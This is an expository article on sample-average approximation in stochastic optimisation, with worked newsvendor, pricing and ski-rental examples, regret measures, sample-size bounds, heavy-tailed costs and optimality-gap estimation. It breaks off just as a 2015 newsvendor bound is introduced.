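# Sample-average approximation: when optimising against past data is safe and when it fails

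## What sample-average approximation does

Sample-average approximation (SAA) is a method for choosing a decision whose cost depends on something not yet known. A shop, for example, must order stock before it knows the season's demand. Someone using SAA gathers a sample of past or simulated outcomes, works out what each possible decision would have cost under each outcome, and chooses the decision with the lowest average cost. This treats the sample as if it showed every possible outcome and how likely each one is. Operations researchers also call the method empirical optimisation, while statisticians and machine-learning researchers call the same idea empirical risk minimisation.

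### The true problem and its sample version

Write x for the decision, ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the unknown outcome, and g(x, ξ) for the cost of having chosen x when ξ occurs. If ξ follows a probability distribution P, the decision maker would like to solve the "true" problem:

minimise E[g(x, ξ)] over all allowed decisions x,

where E stands for the expected value under P. With n observations ξ₁, …, ξₙ in hand, the SAA problem is:

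minimise (1/n) · (g(x, ξ₁) + … + g(x, ξₙ)) over the same decisions.

If g measures revenue instead of cost, both problems become maximisations. The SAA problem is the true problem with the true distribution replaced by the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observations probability 1/n and all unobserved outcomes probability zero. An outcome missing from the sample therefore has no influence on the decision, however high its cost.

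SAA replaces one problem with another that still has to be solved, so it is not an algorithm, as Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2014) point out in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*. The second problem is usually easier, because nothing in it is random once the observations are in, and ordinary optimisation software can solve it. But the observations came by chance. A different sample would have given a different average cost curve, and quite possibly a different decision, so the quality of an SAA decision depends partly on luck.

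Some of the luck in the sample cancels out when the method compares decisions, because it scores them all on the same observations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Shapiro, 2003) explains why this helps. Choosing between two decisions requires only the difference between their expected costs. The variance of the estimated difference is proportional to the variance of the first cost plus that of the second, minus twice their covariance. If a bad week is bad for both decisions, the covariance is large and the estimated difference varies less than either estimated cost. A sample can therefore rank two decisions correctly even when it is too small to estimate either expected cost accurately.

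The lowest average cost in the sample is a poor forecast of what the chosen decision will cost, because it tends to be too low. The sample average is correct on average for any one decision fixed in advance, but the minimum comes from whichever decision did best on these particular observations, partly through luck. Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, give a short proof that the expected value of the SAA minimum never exceeds the true minimum.

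No one knows exactly who invented the method. Kim, Pasupathy and Henderson (2015), in *A Guide to Sample Average Approximation*, link it to maximum likelihood estimation in statistics, which picks the parameter with the best average score on the data. Within operations research, they find its strongest roots in two variants from the 1990s, the "stochastic counterpart method" and "sample-path optimisation". The name seems to come from an article on discrete problems that Kleywegt, Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello published at the start of the 2000s. In an early version of that article, Kleywegt and Shapiro called the idea natural and said that various authors had used it over the years.

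### Two uses: a known model and a limited history

The same formula serves two quite different purposes, and much of the optimism in the older literature belongs to only one of them.

In the first case, the decision maker knows the distribution P but cannot compute the expectation. Shapiro gives the example of a problem with 100 independent uncertain quantities, each of which can take three values. There are 3¹⁰⁰ scenarios, roughly 5 followed by 47 zeros, which is too many for any computer to add up the cost over all of them. But a computer can draw a few thousand scenarios at random from P (Monte Carlo simulation) and average over those. *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025), which concerns the choice of products to put on sale, states explicitly that it uses the method this way and not with historical data, and that enough draws will make the approximation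 as accurate as one likes. The draws in that paper come from a distribution estimated beforehand, so the accuracy is relative to that estimate, and more draws will not correct errors in it.

In the second use, P is unknown and the decision maker has only observations from it. In Lam (2021), *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, the decision maker must choose using an i.i.d. sample, meaning observations drawn independently from the same distribution. More data may not exist. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, observe that a year of weekly demand for a product gives only tens of observations, and that going further back means assuming demand has not changed. *Sample Complexity of Data-driven Multistage Stochastic Programming under Markovian Uncertainty* (2024) contrasts this with the case of those who can generate as many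 samples as they need, for whom scarcity is not the main worry. *Harmonizing SAA and DRO* (2025) points out that SAA does badly when data are few because it relies on the data alone and ignores anything else the decision maker may know.

The two uses are mathematically alike, since both start from n independent draws from P, but they differ in whether the decision maker can choose n. A small example from Kleywegt and Shapiro shows how much this can matter. It has three options, the second of which never gains or loses anything. In the usual state, the first gains 1 and the third loses 2. In a rare state, with probability 1/(k + 1), the first loses 2k and the third gains k. The second option is best in expectation, as the other two each lose a little under 1. Yet a sample without the rare state makes the first option look best, and a sample of k/2 or fewer observations that includes it makes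 the third look best. For k = 1,000, no sample of 500 or fewer can lead to the right choice. With a simulator, this is easily fixed by drawing a few thousand more observations. With one observation a week, the decision maker would choose wrongly for nearly ten years.

Both uses assume that every decision can be scored on every observation. Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022), in *Beyond IID*, call this "perfect counterfactual evaluation". Simulations meet this assumption automatically. Historical data meet it only if they record the outcome itself, unaffected by what the decision maker did at the time. Data shaped by past decisions may not meet it. For example, when a shop sells out, its records show how much it sold but not how much customers wanted to buy.

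### Three decision problems

The test cases from here on are three standard problems that Besbes and colleagues treat side by side. Their formulations look similar, but SAA behaves very differently on them.

**The newsvendor problem.** A seller chooses a stock level x before knowing demand ξ. Each unit of unmet demand costs s and each unit left over costs h, so that

g(x, ξ) = s · max(ξ − x, 0) + h · max(x − ξ, 0).

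To find the best stock, imagine adding one unit at a time. An extra unit saves s if demand turns out to exceed the current stock, and otherwise it costs h. Adding units pays as long as s times the probability of the first case exceeds h times the probability of the second, and this stops being so when the probability that demand is at most x reaches

q = s / (s + h).

This number is the critical quantile. If each unit short costs nine times as much as each unit left over, q is 0.9, and the best stock level covers demand nine times out of ten. SAA applies the same argument to the sample, using shares of past demands in place of probabilities. The answer is the empirical q-quantile, which is the demand at position qn, rounded up to a whole number, when the n past demands are sorted from smallest to largest.

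Take s = 9 and h = 1, and suppose the last ten demands, already sorted, were

12, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 28, 40.

Here qn = 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the SAA stock level is the ninth smallest demand, 28. With 28 units in stock, the nine smaller demands would have left 16, 13, 11, 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 0 units over, a total of 74 units at a cost of 74. The largest demand would have exceeded the stock by 12 units, at a cost of 108. The total cost is 182, or 18.2 per period. A stock of 24 would have cost 22.2 per period, and a stock equal to the average demand, 21.8, would have cost 27.8.

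Every stock level from 28 to 40 would have cost exactly 18.2, because each extra unit in that range adds 1 to the cost in nine periods and saves 9 in the other. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan note that every sample quantile solves the SAA problem, and taking the lowest one is a convention. The tie arises only because qn is a whole number. With eleven demands, qn would be 9.9 and the tenth smallest demand would be the only solution. Under the convention, the size of the largest demand doesn't affect the choice, which would still be 28 if that demand were 400 instead of 40.

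**The pricing problem.** A seller posts a price x to a customer who buys if the product is worth at least x to them. The customer's value ξ is unknown, and the seller wants to maximise revenue:

g(x, ξ) = x if ξ ≥ x, and 0 otherwise.

Expected revenue is the price times the probability that a customer's value is at least that high. A higher price earns more per sale but loses some sales. SAA estimates the probability by the share of past values at or above the price, and chooses the price that maximises the resulting revenue. If four past customers had values of 3, 5, 8 and 10, a price of 3 sells to all of them and earns 3 per customer on average. A price of 5 sells to three and earns 3.75, a price of 8 sells to two and earns 4, and a price of 10 sells to one and earns 2.5. The SAA price is therefore 8. Only the observed values need checking, because any price between two of them can be raised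 to the higher one without losing a sale. The SAA price therefore always equals some past customer's value.

**The ski-rental problem.** A skier can rent skis for 1 per day or buy them once for b, and does not know how long the trip will last. The skier decides afresh each morning, but any such plan comes down to one number, the length of time x to go on renting before buying. If the trip lasts ξ days, the cost is

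g(x, ξ) = ξ if ξ ≤ x, and b + x if ξ > x.

Setting x = 0 means buying at once, and setting x at the longest possible trip means never buying. Besbes and colleagues treat the problem as a model of a more general choice between continuing with a mediocre process and paying to replace it. SAA picks the rental duration that would have been cheapest on average over past trips. Say skis cost 10 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and four past trips lasted 2, 3, 4 and 30 days. Buying at once would have cost 10 per trip, and never buying would have cost an average of 9.75. Renting for four days and then buying would have cost 2, 3, 4 and 14, an average of 5.75. No other duration does better, so SAA picks four days.

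In the newsvendor problem, a small change in demand changes the cost only slightly, but in the other two problems a small change can make the cost jump, which will matter later. At a price of 8, a customer whose value falls from 8 to 7.99 no longer buys, so revenue drops from 8 to 0. A skier who plans to buy skis after four days pays 4 for a four-day trip but 14 for one that runs even slightly longer.

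### How to measure the quality of a decision

The costs in the examples so far are all measured on the sample, but the decision maker cares about the expected cost under the true distribution P. The usual benchmark is the oracle decision, the one that somebody who knew P would take. Regret is the expected cost of the chosen decision minus that of the oracle decision. (For revenue, the subtraction goes the other way.) Relative regret is regret divided by the oracle's expected cost.

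Suppose the ten demands above were drawn from a uniform distribution between 10 and 40. The 0.9-quantile is then 37, so the oracle stocks 37 and pays an average of 13.5 per period. The SAA stock of 28 costs an average of 27, so its regret is 13.5 and its relative regret is 100%. The cost estimated from the sample was 18.2, about a third too low.

These ten demands were unlucky, so the method should be judged on more than one sample. Expected regret is the average regret over all the samples that P might have produced. For samples of ten from this distribution, the SAA stock costs about 16.4 on average, which makes the expected relative regret about 21%. A high-probability guarantee instead gives a level that the regret will stay below in, say, 95% of samples. In the example, slightly fewer than 5% of samples lead to a stock of 28 or lower, and overstocking can never increase the cost by a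 comparable amount, so the relative regret is below 100% with 95% probability.

Average regret can be low even if a few samples lead to very high regret. A 95% guarantee puts no limit on the loss in the remaining 5% of cases, which is a serious gap if the worry is a rare disaster. However, a high-probability bound that covers every level of regret at once also implies a bound on the average. Besbes and Mouchtaki use this to convert a 2015 newsvendor result by Levi and colleagues so that they can compare it with their own.

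Relative regret can also mislead, because it depends on what one counts as the cost. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan give the example of a newsvendor who buys at 5, sells at 6 and salvages leftovers at 1. Each unit short forgoes a margin of 1 and each unit left over loses 4, so q is 0.2. With exponentially distributed demand averaging 10, the best stock is 2.23, but SAA gave 1.46 on one simulated sample of ten. The regret of that stock is about 0.12 per season. The same loss is about 1.4% of the oracle's shortage and surplus costs, but about 11% of its expected profit, which is only 1.07. The example also shows that a newsvendor can stock a third less than the best amount and lose very little money.

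All these quantities depend on P, which is unknown when the method is used on historical data. The 21% figure for evenly spread demand is little help to a seller who doesn't know whether demand is evenly spread. Besbes and Mouchtaki therefore consider the worst case, the largest expected relative regret that any demand distribution with a finite mean could produce at a given sample size. Worst-case additive regret is unbounded without some further limit, because multiplying every demand by a thousand also multiplies the newsvendor's regret by a thousand. Besbes and colleagues, who work with additive regret, therefore assume that outcomes lie between 0 and some maximum M, and track how the regret grows with M.

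A worst-case bound is pessimistic, because the distribution that attains it may be very different from the one the seller faces. Lam instead holds P fixed and compares the regret of SAA with that of rival methods as the sample grows. A method that does well by one of these standards can do badly by the other.

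## Why optimising on a sample works, and how much data the general theorems require

SAA gives good decisions when the sample averages are close to the true expected costs. The general theorems quantify how close the averages have to be and how many observations it takes to get them that close when there are many decisions to compare.

### The basic guarantee

Write G(x) for the true expected cost of decision x, and Ĝ(x) for its average cost over the n observations. Let x̂ be the SAA decision, which minimises Ĝ, and x* the oracle decision, which minimises G. The regret is G(x̂) − G(x*). Adding and subtracting the two sample averages splits it into three terms:

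G(x̂) − G(x*) = [G(x̂) − Ĝ(x̂)] + [Ĝ(x̂) − Ĝ(x*)] + [Ĝ(x*) − G(x*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no decision has a lower sample average than x̂. Each of the others is the difference between the true and the sample average for a single decision. If Δ is the largest such difference over all decisions, neither bracket can exceed Δ, and so

regret ≤ 2Δ.

The factor of 2 covers the case where both errors go the wrong way. Suppose the oracle decision costs 10 and a rival costs 11.9, but their sample averages are 11 (1 too high) and 10.9 (1 too low). SAA then picks the rival, and the regret is 1.9. If the optimisation software stops at a decision whose sample average is within δ of the minimum, the middle bracket can be as large as δ and the guarantee becomes 2Δ + δ.

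The oracle decision does not depend on the sample, so the law of large numbers applies to its sample average. It does not apply directly to the sample average of the SAA decision x̂, because x̂ was chosen partly because the sample happened to favour it. We therefore take the largest gap over all decisions, even though only two appear in the formula. A bound that holds for every decision at once covers x̂ whichever decision it turns out to be. Statisticians call this uniform convergence.

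A small Δ is sufficient for low regret but not necessary. If every sample average is 5 too high, Δ is 5, but SAA still picks the oracle decision because the shared error cancels when decisions are compared. Sample sizes based on Δ therefore tend to be too large, sometimes by a lot.

### How many observations for a finite list of decisions

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded quantities lands far from its expected value. If costs always lie between 0 and C, then for any one decision fixed in advance

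P(|Ĝ(x) − G(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²/C²).

With m decisions, the chance that at least one of them has a gap of t or more is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is m times as large (the "union bound"). For a regret below ε, the gap must stay below ε/2 everywhere. Setting t = ε/2, requiring the total chance of failure to be at most α, and solving for n gives

n ≥ (2C²/ε²) · ln(2m/α).

With 1,000 decisions, costs between 0 and 1, a permitted regret of 0.05 and 95% confidence, 2C²/ε² is 800 and ln(2m/α) is ln(40,000), or about 10.6, so the formula gives 8,478 observations. The table shows how this result changes when one of the inputs changes.

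| Change to the example | Observations required |
|---|---|
| None | 8,478 |
| 99.9% confidence instead of 95% | 11,607 |
| 1,000,000 decisions instead of 1,000 | 14,004 |
| Permitted regret of 0.025 instead of 0.05 | 33,910 |
| Costs between 0 and 10 | about 848,000 |
| Costs between 0 and 10,000 | about 848 billion |

Adding decisions or demanding more confidence requires few extra observations, because both enter the bound through a logarithm. A planner with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations to compare, and 58,403 observations are enough for all of them. The permitted regret and the cost range enter as squares, so reducing the regret or widening the range can quickly make the required sample too large to collect. Collecting 848 billion observations at one per second would take almost 27,000 years.

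The required number of observations depends on C and ε only through their ratio, so a problem with costs up to 10,000 and a tolerated regret of 500 again needs 8,478 observations. The hard case is when ordinary costs are around 1 and a disaster costs 10,000, because a tolerance of 500 is then too coarse to distinguish between decisions by their ordinary costs.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the costs, so it must hold even for the most variable distribution in that range. For costs between 0 and 10,000, that distribution is 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, which gives a variance of 25 million. A loss of 10,000 that occurs once in 10,000 periods has a variance of only about 10,000. There is a bound that uses the variance, and it should therefore require far fewer observations for such a loss.

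### Variance, and the margin between good and bad decisions

Kleywegt and Shapiro study finite lists of decisions and first consider what happens as the sample grows without limit. With probability one, SAA selects only truly optimal decisions once the sample is large enough. Their proof again uses the gap Δ. A decision is unacceptable if its regret exceeds ε, and the margin is the smallest amount by which any unacceptable decision's regret exceeds ε. Once Δ is below half the margin, no unacceptable decision can have the lowest sample average. The margin is positive because the list is finite, and Δ eventually falls below any positive number. But the sample size at which this happens is random, so the theorem gives no n at which one can safely stop.

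Kleywegt and Shapiro also show that the probability that SAA selects an unacceptable decision falls exponentially with n. If 1,000 more observations cut it to a tenth, roughly another 1,000 will cut it to a hundredth. This result requires extreme costs to become rare at least exponentially fast as they get larger (technically, the moment generating function must be finite near zero). Kleywegt and Shapiro concede that no one can calculate or even estimate the exponential rate before solving the problem, and they regard the result as mainly theoretical.

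The rate depends on the margin between the best decision and the runner-up. In the example with 1,000 decisions and costs between 0 and 1, if the best decision beats every other by at least 0.2, about 530 observations are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. If the runner-up is only 0.001 behind, the same calculation gives 21 million, but choosing the runner-up by mistake would raise the expected cost by only 0.001. Finding the best decision can take much more data than finding a good one, and most decision makers only need a good one.

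An explicit sample size came with the final version of the article, which Kleywegt and Shapiro published with Homem-de-Mello in 2002. As Shapiro (2001), in *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, sets it out, SAA has regret of at most ε with probability at least 1 − α if

n ≥ (3σ²/ε²) · ln(m/α).

Here σ² is the largest variance, over all unacceptable decisions, of the difference in cost between that decision and an optimal one. Taking the difference cancels the luck that the two decisions share, a cancellation not used in the argument from Δ. The 3 comes from an approximation for small ε. If the software solves the sample problem only to within δ, then (ε − δ)² replaces ε², so a δ of half the permitted regret ε quadruples the required sample size.

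For 1,000 decisions, a permitted regret of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 1,189 observations when the variance is 0.1, about a seventh of Hoeffding's number. When the variance is 1, the largest possible for costs between 0 and 1, it gives 11,885, so Hoeffding's bound is better. For the loss of 10,000 that occurs once in 10,000 periods, the formula gives about 119 million observations. This is about seven thousand times fewer than Hoeffding's 848 billion, but still far more than historical data could supply.

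Shapiro warns that such estimates are too conservative for practical use. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan give the same warning and add that σ² can be hard to estimate. Rare disasters cause a worse problem than ordinary estimation error, because if the disaster has not yet happened, the sample variance leaves it out and the formula gives a misleadingly small n. Having few decisions to choose from does not help either. In the three-option example from the previous section, m is only 3, but the required sample still grows with k, entirely through σ².

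Swamy and Shmoys give a sample size that does not depend on the variance for a large class of two-stage linear problems, in which a planner buys some capacity now and covers any shortfall later at a higher price. The sample size is polynomial in the size of the problem, the inverse of the desired accuracy, and λ, the largest ratio of later to present prices. The dependence on λ is unavoidable. If capacity costs 1,000 times as much later, buying now pays off when the chance of needing it exceeds 1 in 1,000. A planner with 50 observations cannot reliably tell a chance of 1 in 500 from a chance of zero, but should buy now in the first case and not in the second.

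### Continuous decisions and the number of dimensions

Stock levels and prices vary continuously, so there are infinitely many decisions and the union bound fails. The standard remedy is a grid. Suppose a decision consists of d numbers, the set of allowed decisions has diameter D, and expected cost changes by at most L per unit of distance. A grid with spacing ε/(2L) has at most (2DL/ε)^d points, and moving from any decision to the nearest grid point changes the expected cost by at most ε/2. That leaves ε/2 for sampling error on the grid. Putting these numbers into the formula for finite lists gives, for an exactly solved sample problem,

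n ≥ (12σ²/ε²) · (d · ln(2DL/ε) + ln(1/α)).

With D = L = 1, σ² = 0.1, a permitted regret of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 19,000 observations for 10 dimensions and 179,000 for 100. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension d, but the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows only linearly with d.

The factor d may be real, or it may come from the crude method of proof. A simple example shows how dimension can do harm. Suppose there are 10,000 dials, whose settings must have squares that sum to at most 1. In each period about half of the dials are picked at random, and the cost is the sum of the squares of their settings. Leaving every dial at zero has zero cost and is optimal. After ten periods, the probability that a given dial has never been picked is 1 in 1,024, so about ten dials will never have been picked. Setting one of these to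 1 and leaving the rest at zero would have had zero cost in the past, so it ties with the optimal decision on the sample, but its expected cost is 0.5.

The dials far outnumber the observations in this example, but SAA can also fail in much less extreme cases. *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* (Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski, 2017) shows that for any dimension d ≥ 3, there are convex problems (bowl-shaped cost curves with no false minima) on which SAA can fail with up to d observations. With probability at least 63%, some decision that is optimal on the sample has a regret of at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible regret. So the sample size sometimes has to grow in proportion to d.

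The grid bound still overstates how fast the required sample grows with dimension. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2016 that some convex problems need a sample of order d/ε + 1/ε², and Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff later showed that, up to logarithmic factors, a sample of this size is enough for every SAA solution to be within ε of optimal. The grid argument gives d/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, d/ε is 2,000 and d/ε² is 40,000, ignoring constants.

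Estimating the lowest achievable cost is easier than finding a decision that achieves it. Guigues and colleagues prove that for convex problems over a ball, the number of observations needed to estimate the minimum does not depend on the dimension d, given fixed limits on the noise in the costs and their slopes. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so if the sample curve has about the right height and almost no slope at the true optimum x*, its minimum cannot be far below the true one. In high dimensions, a planner may therefore have an accurate estimate of the lowest cost without knowing which decision achieves it.

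In the dial example, the failure depends on a tie, because leaving every dial at zero is also optimal on the sample. A small penalty for moving away from a default decision would break the tie correctly. Liu and Tong (2024), in *Metric Entropy-Free Sample Complexity Bounds for Sample Average Approximation*, prove sample-size bounds without a separate dimension term for SAA with a penalty of this kind. They prove the same for plain SAA if the problem is strongly convex, meaning the cost curves upwards everywhere at least as fast as some fixed parabola.

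The reason strong convexity helps is that no single observation can then move the decision much. Suppose each observation's cost curve has a slope of at most L and curves upwards at a rate of at least μ. Replacing one of the n observations moves the SAA decision by at most 2L/(μn), and so changes the cost of that decision, under any given outcome, by at most 2L²/(μn). Now compare the cost of the SAA decision on an observation it used with its cost on a fresh one. The difference is on average no larger than that same amount, and because the sample minimum is on average no higher than the true minimum,

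expected regret ≤ 2L²/(μn).

This bound does not depend on the dimension d. With L = μ = 1, 40 observations are enough for an expected regret of 0.05.

This older argument assumes a single limit on the slope that holds for every possible observation, which rules out, for example, linear problems whose cost coefficients follow a normal distribution. Liu and Tong replace this assumption with weaker conditions, such as a finite variance of the slopes. Their results also help to explain why SAA and stochastic mirror descent had performed about equally well in experiments, although earlier theory implied that SAA needed about d times as many observations. Stochastic mirror descent adjusts its decision in small steps as it processes observations. Liu and Tong acknowledge that the constants in their bounds may grow with d in unfavourable problems, so their results do not contradict the failures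 that Guigues and colleagues found.

### What happens in typical problems

These bounds have to cover every problem with the given constants, and most problems are easier than the worst case. A newsvendor simulation by Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan illustrates this with the earlier seller, who faces exponential demand, buys at 5 and sells at 6. They drew 1,000 samples of 270 demands each. The SAA stock levels had a mean of 2.24 and a standard deviation of 0.308, close to the 2.23 and 0.304 that large-sample theory predicts.

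Near a smooth minimum, cost rises with the square of the distance from the best decision, so these small errors in stock lead to an average regret of only about 0.02 per season. The sample estimate of the cost at the best stock level has a standard error of 0.17, roughly nine times as large. That regret is so much smaller than the estimation error does not follow from the inequality regret ≤ 2Δ. In such smooth problems, the typical error in the decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the regret in proportion to 1/n. Lam's theorem that no other method can systematically improve on SAA applies in this large-sample setting.

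When the cost curve has a sharp corner at its minimum, SAA can do even better. With demand equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, every stock level from 2 to 3 is optimal for the same seller. All 1,000 samples in the simulation led to a stock of exactly 2 or 3. Shapiro describes the general result that, for piecewise linear convex costs and finitely many possible outcomes, the probability that SAA chooses a solution outside the optimal set falls exponentially with n.

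### Heavy-tailed costs

Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded costs, and the exponential results require extreme costs to be exponentially rare. Many financial and insurance losses meet neither condition. If only the variance σ² is known, the elementary tool is Chebyshev's inequality, under which the average of n observations differs from the true mean by t or more with probability at most σ²/(nt²). For 1,000 decisions, a variance of 0.25, a permitted regret of 0.05 and 95% confidence, Chebyshev's inequality with the union bound requires 8 million observations, while Hoeffding's requires 8,478 if costs lie between 0 and 1.

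More refined methods recover much of this loss. *Sample average approximation with heavier tails I* (Oliveira and Thompson, 2017) requires only that the rate at which cost changes with the decision has a finite second moment. Its error bounds still shrink in proportion to 1/√n and grow slowly as the required confidence rises. But the bounds typically depend on quantities calculated from the sample, such as the steepness of the observed cost curves, so a sample that happens to contain more extreme outcomes gives a wider bound. They also depend on the number of dimensions, through a measure of the size of the decision set.

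High confidence can require far more data when tails are heavy. Liu and Tong bound the distance between the SAA decision and the oracle decision for strongly convex problems. When only the variance of the slopes is finite, the sample size in their bound grows in proportion to one over the permitted chance of failure, so moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 50 times as many observations. Bounds for light tails replace that factor with its logarithm, and the same move would then take at most 2.3 times as many.

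Sometimes SAA has a tiny chance of failure and an infinite average error at the same time. Jiang and Pananjady (2026), in *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization*, give an example with a single number x to choose. The cost is

Ax²/2 + bx,

where A and b are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, A around a mean of 1 and b around a mean of −1. The expected cost is x²/2 − x, so the best decision is x = 1. SAA replaces A and b by their sample averages Ā and b̄, and if Ā is positive it chooses x = −b̄/Ā.

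The SAA solution involves dividing by Ā, which is normal with mean 1 and variance 1/n, so it can fall arbitrarily close to zero however large n is. The sample cost curve is then almost flat and its minimum is extremely far away. The squared error grows like 1/Ā², and the average of 1/Ā² over a normal distribution is infinite because values near zero are not rare enough to offset the huge errors they produce. If Ā is negative, the sample problem has no solution, because the sample cost falls without limit as x moves away in either direction. Regret here is half the squared error, so SAA has infinite expected regret at every sample size.

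Yet someone using SAA here would be very unlikely to notice. With ten observations, Ā is negative about once in 1,300 samples. With 100, the probability is below 10⁻²² and the typical error is about 0.14. Limiting x to between −10 and 10 also removes the infinity, because regret then cannot exceed 60.5. Jiang and Pananjady propose another method, VISOR, which reaches its decision through a series of corrected steps. Its expected squared error in such problems is finite and close to the best possible once the sample is moderately large.

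### Why the lowest sample average is too optimistic

Decision analysts call the downward bias of the sample minimum the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. Suppose a buyer compares ten suppliers, each with a true cost of 100, using independent, normally distributed estimates with a standard error of 5. The lowest estimate will average 92.3 with ten suppliers and 87.5 with 100. Because the suppliers are identical, the buyer cannot choose badly, but will on average pay 7.7 more than the lowest estimate with ten suppliers and 12.5 more with 100.

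In most problems the optimism comes with some regret. For the earlier seller with ten past demands, drawn uniformly between 10 and 40, the oracle's stock costs 13.5 per period and the SAA stock costs 16.4 on average. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan report an exact formula for uniform demand, which implies that the sample minimum is too low on average by a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the oracle's cost (when qn is a whole number). With ten observations the sample minimum averages 12.3, so a seller who budgets from it will spend on average a third more than planned.

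Mak, Morton and Wood proved that the expected bias never increases as the sample grows. The bias shrinks faster when there is a single best decision than when several tie for the true optimum. In a tie, one of the decisions usually looks better than it is, and the bias typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The buyer with ten identical suppliers therefore needs four times as much data to halve the bias.

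### Estimating the optimality gap

General bounds are too loose to certify a particular decision, but anyone with a simulator can check one directly. This literature calls the regret of a given decision its optimality gap, and simulation can estimate it. Kleywegt and Shapiro describe the following procedure for a candidate decision x̂:

1. Draw M independent samples of size n, solve the SAA problem on each, and average the M minimum costs.
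2. Draw one more sample, independent of all the others and usually much larger, and compute the average cost of x̂ on it.
3. Subtract the average minimum from the average cost of x̂.

Step 2 needs a fresh sample because x̂ has an artificially low cost on the sample that produced it. The fresh sample can be large, since scoring one decision takes much less computing than solving an optimisation problem. The average from step 1 is biased downwards, so the procedure overstates the gap on average, which is safer than understating it.

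For the seller with uniform demand, the unlucky stock of 28 has a true cost of 27 and a true gap of 13.5. With samples of ten, the average minimum cost is about 12.3, so the estimated gap is about 14.7. With samples of 100, the average minimum rises to 13.4 and the estimate falls to 13.6. The spread of the M minimum costs and of the costs in the fresh sample gives a margin of error. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan say that 20 to 30 replications are usual.

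A variant by Mak, Morton and Wood scores x̂ on the same M samples that supply the minimum costs and averages the M differences, so much of the random error shared by the two figures cancels. For cases where solving 20 or more problems takes too long, later researchers tried using a single sample, but in some problems the resulting confidence intervals contained the true gap too rarely. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan recommend using at least two samples. They also caution that a large estimated gap does not necessarily mean the decision is bad, because high variance or a large bias can also make the estimate large.

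Replications can also find better decisions, because each one yields a candidate and the candidates can be ranked on a large common sample. *The Sample Average Approximation Method Applied to Stochastic Routing Problems* (2001) applies SAA in this way to three classes of vehicle-routing and similar path problems, and estimates the gap for each candidate. To help decide when to stop, Kleywegt and Shapiro calculate that after 50 replications without improvement, and with no prior view of the odds, one can be 95% sure that the chance of the next one doing better is at most 5.7%. But if every sample of the chosen size leads to the wrong decision, as in their three-option example, more replications won't help and the samples need to be larger.

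With historical data, fresh samples must come from the same limited supply. A seller with 50 weeks of demand could divide them into five groups of ten, but each group would then have the larger bias of a ten-week sample, and any weeks kept back for evaluation could not be used to choose the stock. Dividing the data also adds no information. If the 50 weeks include no disaster, neither does any group, and the estimated gap can be close to zero even for a decision that a disaster would make ruinous.

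## The newsvendor problem: near-optimal decisions from tens of observations

The general theorems can require thousands of observations even for an easy problem. For the newsvendor problem, researchers have calculated that SAA often actually needs fewer than a hundred. The problem suits SAA because the decision depends on a single quantile of demand and a small error in stock costs little. The results below assume an i.i.d. sample that records demand in full, and a future that follows the same distribution.

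### Why the newsvendor problem is easy

Let F(z) be the probability that demand is at most z. As before, the unit that brings the stock up to z is worth stocking as long as F(z) is below the critical quantile q. Stocking it costs h · F(z) on average and leaving it out costs s · (1 − F(z)), so the wrong choice costs an extra (s + h) · |F(z) − q|. Adding up the wrong choices between the oracle's stock x* and the SAA stock x̂ gives

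regret = (s + h) · ∫ (F(z) − q) dz, with z running from x* to x̂.

In the earlier example, s = 9, h = 1 and demand is uniform between 10 and 40. The oracle stocks 37 units and SAA stocks 28. Leaving out the unit just above 28 costs 10 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 3, and the cost of leaving out each further unit falls steadily to zero at 37. The total regret is half of 9 × 3, or 13.5, as before. It does not depend on how demand is distributed above 37, and the units closest to 37 add almost nothing to it.

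The SAA stock is the point at which the empirical distribution function F̂ reaches q, so the regret is small if F̂ is close to F. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest gap K between the two functions, which is called the Kolmogorov distance:

P(K ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same limit for the gap at one fixed z, so covering all stock levels at once requires no extra observations and no grid or union bound.

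Ma, Li and Zhang (2025), in *7 Proofs of Data-driven Newsvendor, part 1*, use this for a very short proof. Suppose SAA stocks too little. Since F̂ has reached q at x̂, F is at least q − K there, and F can only rise from that point on. Each unit wrongly left out therefore costs at most (s + h)K. If demand lies between 0 and M, no more than M units can be wrong, so

regret ≤ (s + h) · M · K.

The argument for overstocking is similar. With 95% confidence, K is below 1.36/√n, and the average regret is at most about 1.14 · (s + h) · M/√n.

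### Guarantees for every demand distribution

The bound above is useless if M is unknown or infinite. Relative regret avoids the problem, because demand that varies widely also raises the oracle's cost. Levi, Roundy and Shmoys (2007), in *Provably Near-Optimal Sampling-Based Policies for Stochastic Inventory Control Models*, proved that the relative regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α if

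n ≥ (9/ε²) · ln(2/α) / (2 · min(q, 1 − q)²).

This bound holds for any demand distribution with a finite mean and any ε up to 1. For q = 0.9, a relative regret of 10% and 95% confidence, the bound gives a sample size of about 166,000 observations. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (Chen and Ma, 2024) tightened the argument, replacing the 9 with (2 + ε)², which roughly halves the number to 81,000.

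Levi, Perakis and Uichanco (2015), in *The Data-Driven Newsvendor Problem*, found a better bound:

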